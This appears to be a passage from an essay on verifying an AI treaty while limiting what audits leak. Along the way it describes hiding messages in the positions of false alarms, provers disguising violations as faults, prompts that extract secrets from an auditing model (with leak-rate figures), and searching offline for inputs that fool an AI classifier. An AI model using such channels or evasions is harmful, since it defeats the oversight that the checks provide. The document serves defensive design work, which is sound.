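If the false alarm rate stays fixed, the channel grows with the size of the audit. At a million answers a day, closer to the scale that Cankaya expects, one false alarm in 1,000 answers would mean 1,000 a day, and their positions could carry half a megabyte a year. Ten false alarms among the million could carry about 178 bits a day, not much more than in the smaller audit. A treaty should therefore limit the number of false alarms, because a limit on the percentage would allow more leakage as the audit grew.

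### Shrinking the channel

The table shows how many bits false alarms could carry in a year under different rules. The figures are illustrative and assume that the parties have closed every other channel. Every row except the one on random checks assumes 10,000 checks a day.

| False alarms allowed | What the verifier sees | Most bits per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | Which checks raised them | 40,500 |
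| 10 a day | Only each day's total | 1,260 |
| 3 a month, in 3,000 random checks | Which checks raised them | 385 |
| 10 a year | Which checks raised them | 196 |
| 10 a year | Only the day of each | 64 |
| 10 a year | Only the total, at the end of the year | 3.5 |

Selecting records at random does not stop a device from marking positions on the list of selected records, because the verifier eventually sees that list. But if both sides draw the records with a joint coin toss, the verifier cannot use its choice of records to send the device instructions, for example about which project to report on. A random sample can also be small. By Cankaya's figures, 3,000 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding a problem that affects one record in 1,000, however large the archive is. Fewer checks give the device fewer positions to mark and fewer tolerated faults.

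Hiding which check failed removes most of the remaining capacity. If the verifier learns only the number of false alarms on a given day, from zero to ten, it gets at most 3.5 bits instead of 111. But if a violation is real, the verifier needs to know which record was involved. The auditing environment can therefore repeat each failed check on other hardware before releasing any result. If every machine confirms the failure, it is probably genuine, and the environment can identify the record. If only the verifier's machine reports a failure, the environment adds it to the total without revealing which check failed.

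A cap on unexplained faults works best together with this secrecy, because ten faults a year at known positions could still carry a 128-bit key. The cap would also have to cover other devices that can signal the verifier. Cankaya's design includes sensors that listen for suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the prover's servers. These sensors can send the verifier only an alarm, but a false alarm could also carry information.

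To set the cap, the parties need to know how often the equipment fails when nobody is cheating. Cankaya calls for tests before the system goes into use to identify typical false positives and their causes. Looking for patterns in the faults would not help much, because a verifier can encrypt its hidden message so that the positions of the faults look random. The number of faults is harder to disguise, because a machine that fails far more often than it did in the tests would draw attention, and Cankaya assumes that both sides want to cheat without being noticed.

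The prover could then ask to open the machine. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a similar precaution against hidden functions in treaty equipment, in which one side builds several copies of a device and the other takes a sample of them apart. Taking devices apart is less reassuring for modern chips. Cankaya notes that researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He also says that arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

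A prover can also abuse the tolerance for faults. If a lab is about to fail a check, it can make its own machine return a different answer from the others, so that the violation looks like another unexplained fault. If the treaty tolerated ten of these a year without follow-up, the lab could hide ten violations. The environment should repeat every check in which the machines' answers differ. The hash keeps the prover from changing the record before the repeat.

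The parties also need a rule for assigning faults. If two machines agree and one does not, the fault could count against the owner of the one that disagrees. This would stop either side from causing many disagreements with little penalty, but it would make the third party's machine the tie-breaker. A verifier that secretly controlled that machine could raise false alarms at will, and the faults would count against the prover.

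## How could a treaty ration questions and still catch violations?

A cap on alarms limits what a dishonest machine can send, but it could also help a violator avoid detection. A treaty can tightly limit answers and still allow thorough inspection, because the auditing environment can examine hundreds of records a day and release only one word.

### Many checks, one answer

Suppose the environment checks 300 records a day, which the two sides draw at random. If a share v of the lab's records breaks a rule, the chance that a day's sample includes at least one of them is

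1 − (1 − v)^300

The table gives this chance for different shares. The calculations about the scheme in this section are illustrative. They assume that the share stays constant and, until classifier errors are included, that every check of a record gives the correct result.

| Share of records that break a rule | Caught within a day | Within 30 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
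| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 0.9% | 10% |

Random sampling catches repeated violations, but it is a poor way to find one banned training run among a million experiment logs. A lab has only a few dozen large training runs, however, so the environment can check all of those.

If the environment released every answer, the verifier would receive 109,500 a year. Instead it can release one answer a day at a fixed hour: "pass" if all 300 records passed and "fail" otherwise. Detection is just as likely, because the environment does the same work. Suppose the treaty also allows at most three fails a year. Counting the transcripts with few exceptions, as before, gives

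1 + 365 + 66,430 + 8,038,030 ≈ 8.1 million

possible years, so the transcript can leak at most about 23 bits a year. The next table compares this rule with others.

| What the verifier receives | Most bits per year | Records behind one fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer, no limit on fails | 109,500 | 1 |
| Every answer, at most 3 fails a year | 48 | 1 |
| One answer a day, at most 3 fails | 23 | 300 |
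| One answer a week, at most 3 fails | 15 | 2,100 |
| One answer a month, at most 3 fails | 8 | about 9,000 |

The rule resembles the sparse vector technique in charging mainly for alarms, but it adds no noise, so it also works for outright bans.

### The price of batching

The verifier learns from a daily fail that at least one of 300 records broke at least one rule. If the list contains six rules, there are 1,800 combinations of record and rule, and identifying the right one reveals another 10.8 bits. Tracing all three fails would bring the year's total to about 55 bits. The environment would have revealed the same 55 bits by releasing every answer separately and naming the rule behind each fail. Batching therefore reduces what the verifier learns only when a fail goes untraced. Its main benefit is that the two sides can discuss whether a fail is worth tracing before the verifier learns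 the details.

A batch result also doesn't show how many records are bad, since one bad record and 200 bad records both return "fail". The environment could answer a second question after each fail, such as whether more than ten records were bad, which would reveal one more bit. Weekly or monthly batches leak less but let a violation continue longer before anyone finds out.

The treaty also has to say what happens after the third fail, since a cheating lab could otherwise fail early to escape further checks. A lab that breaks the rules in 1 per cent of its records would reach the third fail in about three days. The third fail should therefore trigger an inspection on terms both sides agreed in advance, and anything the inspection reveals adds to the 23 bits.

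### Who chooses the questions and the records

If the verifier could ask any question, it could use one answer a day to run any of the earlier searches, and the cap on fails would still let it learn up to about 23 well-chosen bits a year. A fixed list restricts those bits to compliance, but it misses violations that nobody foresaw when they wrote it. As a compromise, both sides could amend the list once a year and apply each new version only to records whose hashes arrive afterwards. Otherwise, after a change to an approved list, the verifier could work out a lab's training method by comparing the old and new answers about the same record.

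Random selection makes violations harder to find because it ignores what the verifier already knows. Suppose an archive of a million records contains one that proves a violation, and a whistleblower narrows the search to 3,000 records. If the verifier can use its 300 daily checks on those records, it has a 10 per cent chance of finding the right one each day, compared with 0.03 per cent if it draws at random from the whole archive. But a verifier that can choose which records to check can also target the projects it is most curious about.

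A treaty could have one daily answer cover 290 random records and ten that the verifier picks. If a neutral party merged the two lists, the prover couldn't tell which records the verifier had asked for, so the whistleblower's tip would stay hidden. The picks should come from records whose hashes are already on file. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that if sampling happens while the work is running, a prover may change its behavior based on which items the verifier selects.

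### How long a budget lasts and who shares it

The limit of 23 bits a year adds up to 230 bits over ten years. Allowing only three fails in the whole ten years would reduce the total to 33 bits, but an honest lab would find that limit hard to meet. It would have to get through more than a million checks with almost no false alarms, and a few early ones would use up the allowance for the decade.

A renewable budget is more practical if the treaty also limits how long each record stays open to questions. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data for a short time, perhaps days, especially when the checks find no discrepancies. They also suggest that the verifier pick a small sample blindly from the hashes, so that the prover needs to store only that sample. Deleting the rest limits what the verifier can ever learn better than a budget does, but it destroys evidence that a whistleblower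 might point to a year later.

Sharing an account helps both sides. If each of five governments ran 300 checks and got its own daily answer, together they could learn up to 115 bits a year. If they shared one batch of 1,500 checks instead, the limit would stay at 23 bits, and the checks would catch a lab with violations in 1 record in 1,000 on 78 per cent of days. Each government would have to trust the joint answer, so each might want its own computer in the auditing environment. A larger batch would also require a lower false-alarm rate per check.

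### How weapons inspectors limit their answers

Nuclear inspectors have used one-word answers since the 1980s. In 1980 six countries with gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, began working with the International Atomic Energy Agency and its European counterpart on inspections that would not expose the centrifuges' design. *Information Barriers*, a history by Close, MacArthur and Nicholas (2001) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes an instrument that grew out of these requirements. It examined the gas in pipes outside the centrifuge area and could report only that low-enriched uranium was confirmed, that it was not confirmed, or that the pipe was empty. It printed nothing, and inspectors erased its data after each session. As with refusals, three possible messages can carry at most 1.6 bits.

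Later systems for plutonium weapon components measured properties such as mass, age and shape inside a shielded cabinet, compared each with an unclassified threshold, and lit a red or green light. If anyone opened the cabinet, a monitoring circuit cut the power, which erased the memory. The designers chose to measure as accurately as possible and then hide the measurements, because deliberately crude ones would lead to more false conclusions.

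According to MacArthur (2000), in an earlier article also called *Information Barriers*, such a barrier must keep classified information in and convince the inspector that the light really depends on the object in the cabinet. To convince inspectors, the plutonium systems had an open mode, in which both sides could watch every step of a measurement on an unclassified object. An auditing environment could have an open mode too. The two sides could run it on public research code and compare its verdicts with their own, then switch off the display and load the lab's records.

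These precedents are mostly demonstrations. *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* (Kerr, Decman and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that displayed the result of a plutonium mass threshold test. It was built for an American and British exercise in 2011, and the two countries tested it extensively in 2013 and 2014. But according to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018), worries about leakage have kept countries from putting warhead authentication into practice for more than fifty years.

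### Thresholds that stay put

A red or green light protects a secret only while the threshold stays fixed. Suppose an inspector knows that a component's mass lies somewhere in a four-kilogram range. If the inspector could reset the threshold before each measurement, eight measurements would narrow the range to about 16 grams, using the same halving search that reveals a parameter count. Both sides therefore need to agree on the thresholds before the first measurement and keep them fixed.

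American officials have been careful even with fixed thresholds. Eckroade's *Declassification Determination* cleared a threshold of 500 grams of uranium-235 for research on verification technology but kept the results of measuring actual weapon components classified.

Macdonald and Kemp worked out how much an inspector learns from repeated measurements. They start from the gap between the inspector's beliefs and the truth, measured in bits, and define learning as the amount by which a measurement closes it. On average,

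learning = I(Θ; X) + D(p_true(X) ‖ p₀(X))

where Θ stands for the warhead's properties and X for the data. The first term, natural learning, is the mutual information between the two, and the owner can calculate it without guessing what the inspector knows. The second, corrective learning, measures how far the data depart from what the inspector expected. It can be very large if the inspector started out badly wrong, and it depends on the owner's estimate of those beliefs. The owner can therefore calculate a minimum for the leakage but has no general maximum.

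They also found that an inspector learns less and less from successive measurements of the same warhead, unless the results are independent. This is reassuring only while the threshold stays the same.

Inspectors can avoid thresholds by comparing an object with a reference warhead, called a template. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simple analogue circuit that shielded the raw data distinguished depleted uranium, presented as weapon material, from a highly enriched reference. The parties have to agree beforehand which parts of the signal to measure, for how long, and with what statistical test. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that if the template is fake, matching fakes will pass. For AI, the nearest equivalent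 is to compare a model's hash with those on a list of approved models. This check returns only a match or no match, so the verifier has no threshold to move.

Chemical inspectors use a similar method called blinded analysis. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they can analyse a factory sample with an instrument that records the signature of every substance in the sample. In blinded mode, the software compares the signatures with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and shows the inspectors only the matches, so the factory's other products stay hidden. But the inspectors will miss a weapon that isn't in the library. Similarly, an AI treaty verifier who checked against a list of banned training methods would miss any method that isn't on the list.

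### When an AI model gives the answer

Matching a chemical signature is easy to program, but deciding whether a notebook describes banned research takes judgment. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), at Google and Google DeepMind, propose having an AI model make such judgments in what they call a trusted capable model environment. The parties agree on the model, the exact prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model must be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one case to the next.

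One of their examples resembles a treaty. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores its users' private data unsafely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. The model reads the company's code and database but may answer only yes or no. Both sides are told of any violation.

A stateless model cannot count the questions it has answered, so a treaty would need a separate program to record the fails. There is also no proof that the model's judgment is correct. Shumailov and colleagues accept that their guarantees depend on how well the model behaves, rather than on mathematics as in cryptography.

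Duddu and He (2026) built and tested a working version, which they describe in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. The model runs inside a sealed area of a processor, which signs a record of the model, inputs and outputs that it used. Because their model answers in free text, it needs more protection than one limited to yes or no:

- They train the model to keep secrets even when an attacker disturbs its internal states.
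- A second model reads each answer and looks for leaks, including paraphrases. If it finds one, a third step rewrites the answer.
- The model pads every answer to a fixed length, so that its timing reveals nothing about the content.

They tested three small models on questions about private documents, using prompts designed to extract protected details. The table gives the share of answers that disclosed one, word for word or in paraphrase.

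| Model | No protection | After training | After training and output checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| gemma-2-9b | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 21% | 2% |

The protections lowered accuracy on this task by only one or two points out of 100. On another task, finding what several private collections have in common, they lowered gemma-2-9b's accuracy by 14 points.

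A leak rate of 3 per cent may be acceptable for one question, but a verifier can ask many. If each hostile question independently had a 3 per cent chance of extracting something, 40 of them would have a 70 per cent chance. Duddu and He also describe their figures as a lower bound, because they counted only details that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive, such as names, places and dates. Such a tool would miss a lab's secrets, which are ideas. A treaty should therefore limit the model to one-word answers in routine checks.

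The sealed processor also requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the hostile states Cankaya considers do not trust it. Each state could instead run the same agreed model on its own computers and compare verdicts with the others. The copies' outputs would have to match exactly, which Baker and colleagues think is feasible. They list six causes of differing outputs, such as rounding errors that depend on the order of additions, and a fairly simple remedy for each. If every machine runs the same model, the verifier can no longer blame a false alarm on its own machine's judgment.

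However, the prover would then have a copy of the model too. Shumailov and colleagues warn that an openly available model lets an adversary search offline for inputs that fool it. The prover could rewrite a notebook until the model passed it and only then commit its hash. To prevent this, the parties could choose the model after the record's hash is on file and use it to judge each record only once.

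### How classifier errors use up the alarms

Random sampling still works well when the classifier misses some violations. If it catches only half of the bad records it sees, a lab with violations in 1 record in 1,000 still has a 99 per cent chance of being caught within a month. This assumes that the misses are random. A lab that knows how to write notebooks that always pass will avoid detection however many records the environment samples.

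False alarms do much more damage because the treaty allows only three fails a year. If the classifier wrongly fails 1 clean record in 1,000, an honest lab fails on 26 per cent of days and uses up its three fails in about 12 days. Its daily answers look the same as those of a lab that has violations in 1 record in 1,000 and is checked by a perfect classifier. For an honest lab to have a 95 per cent chance of staying within three fails a year, the classifier may wrongly fail only about 1 clean record in 80,000. To show that it is this reliable, testers would need to run it on about 240,000 clean records without a single false alarm. Rowstron's trial, which covered five properties of 21 papers, is far too small to show this.

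Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether the colouring of a random network was valid, meaning that no two linked points had the same colour. When the model accepted a colouring, it was right 83 per cent of the time, but it accepted only 14 per cent of the valid ones. An auditor with that record would fail about six in seven notebooks that contained no violation. The model is old and small by 2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence of what a current one could do. They also found that the model wrote correct code for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself, which suggests using ordinary software for any question it can decide.

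Repeating a failed check on another computer catches hardware faults, but the same classifier will make the same mistake again, so the second check needs a different classifier. If the second classifier wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms, the combined false-alarm rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, which is low enough. However, two models trained on similar data may share their mistakes, and a real violation is now caught only if both classifiers flag it.

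Alternatively, the environment could report a fail only when at least three of the day's 300 records fail. With the original classifier, an honest lab would then have about 1.3 false alarms a year. The cost is weaker detection:

| Share of records that break a rule | Caught with one failed record needed | Caught with three needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% in a day | 64% in a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% in a month | 50% in a month |

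This tolerance suits rules about everyday work. A single violation in one of the few large training runs is serious, so the environment would have to examine each failure there closely instead of ignoring the first two.

### Following up a suspicion

Eventually an answer will be a confirmed fail, or a whistleblower will name a project, and the verifier will want to ask more. Inspectors have a strong case for follow-up questions, because an alarm doesn't deter violations if nobody may investigate it, and they can't pursue a lead by random sampling. A lab could also plan around the daily answer if it knew inspectors could never go beyond it.

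Provers have reason to fear follow-up questions, which let the verifier choose both the question and the record. The fixed list and the random draw had removed that freedom. A verifier can easily claim to be suspicious and say that its grounds are too secret to share. Scher warns that bad actors could misuse verification for purposes such as surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research.

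The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how hard the balance is to strike. According to Scher, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which may not refuse, but no member has ever done so. Perhaps the possibility of an inspection deters violations well enough, or perhaps governments find demanding one too provocative. Either way, if a treaty relied only on a drastic follow-up, its members might never use it.

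Smaller steps are easier to take. Baker and colleagues set out responses to ambiguous evidence, in rising order of severity:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation. Past arms control agreements had standing commissions of experts for this.
2. It concentrates its ordinary checks on the suspect organisation or cluster, for example by sampling more of its records. The extra burden gives the prover a reason to keep its records in order.
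3. The tests release more information, or people read the records. The first readers could be the prover's own employees, and the last would be the verifier's inspectors.
4. In an emergency, the prover shuts down some or all of its AI computers while the investigation continues.

The first two steps leak little because the answers are short. In the third, Baker and colleagues point out, a test could release anything from one bit to terabytes, and a few kilobytes may be enough to leak an algorithm. A treaty should therefore divide this step into fixed stages, such as the name of the rule, then the number of the record, then a single agreed sentence about the finding. The fourth step reveals few secrets but costs the prover a great deal of money, so a hostile verifier might want it just to impose that cost.

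They add that the parties could respond to ambiguous evidence with a partial penalty, or with the full penalty only some of the time, at random. This would deter a lab from committing many small violations, each too uncertain to punish on its own.

### Who decides whether a suspicion is good enough

A neutral adjudicator could decide when the verifier may move to the next stage. For searches of premises, Scher suggests an international judge whom the host country has agreed to. The verifier could show this judge its intelligence in private, without revealing the source to the prover. Shumailov and colleagues similarly mention giving a trusted party limited authority over which queries to run.

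The judge would rule only on the grounds for suspicion, so it would not have to see the lab's records. If it approved a request, the auditing environment would release the next agreed detail. The prover would still learn from an approval that the verifier has good evidence, and perhaps that someone has leaked information. A judge that always sided with one party would be worse than none, and hostile states may struggle to find someone they both trust.

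The treaty could also discourage unfounded investigations. If the verifier could open five investigations a year and got one back whenever it found a violation, it would save them for its best leads. If each investigation can release only one of 1,800 combinations of record and rule, or a finding of no violation, five that found nothing would reveal almost nothing beyond the fact that the suspicions were wrong. But each finding of no violation also rules out a possibility, as in the search that names one research direction at a time, so the treaty has to limit the number of investigations even when none of them finds anything.

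### Letting budgets loosen with age

Many AI secrets lose their value as others discover them. Scher estimates that openly available methods are perhaps several months behind the frontier. A treaty could therefore give the verifier the daily answer at once, the rule behind each fail after a year, and the record itself after three years. A lab considering a violation would know that the verifier will eventually see more, although too late to stop a dangerous system.

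A delay helps only if someone keeps the records, which conflicts with deleting them after a few days. The parties could keep only the records that led to each fail, sealed in the auditing environment, and delete the rest.

Under a treaty that restricts research, secrets may also stay valuable for longer than they do now. Competitors would no longer be allowed to rediscover a training method, and reviewers might stop researchers from publishing it. Some knowledge stays dangerous for decades. American law, for example, still treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists. A fixed release schedule could therefore reveal a method that is still valuable.

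The alternative is to release a record after an event such as the publication of the method or the retirement of the model that used it. But if the prover decides when a secret has expired, the verifier will know that the records still held back are the valuable ones. A fixed calendar that gave every lab the same small number of extensions would reveal less, provided that each lab used all of them whether it needed them or not.
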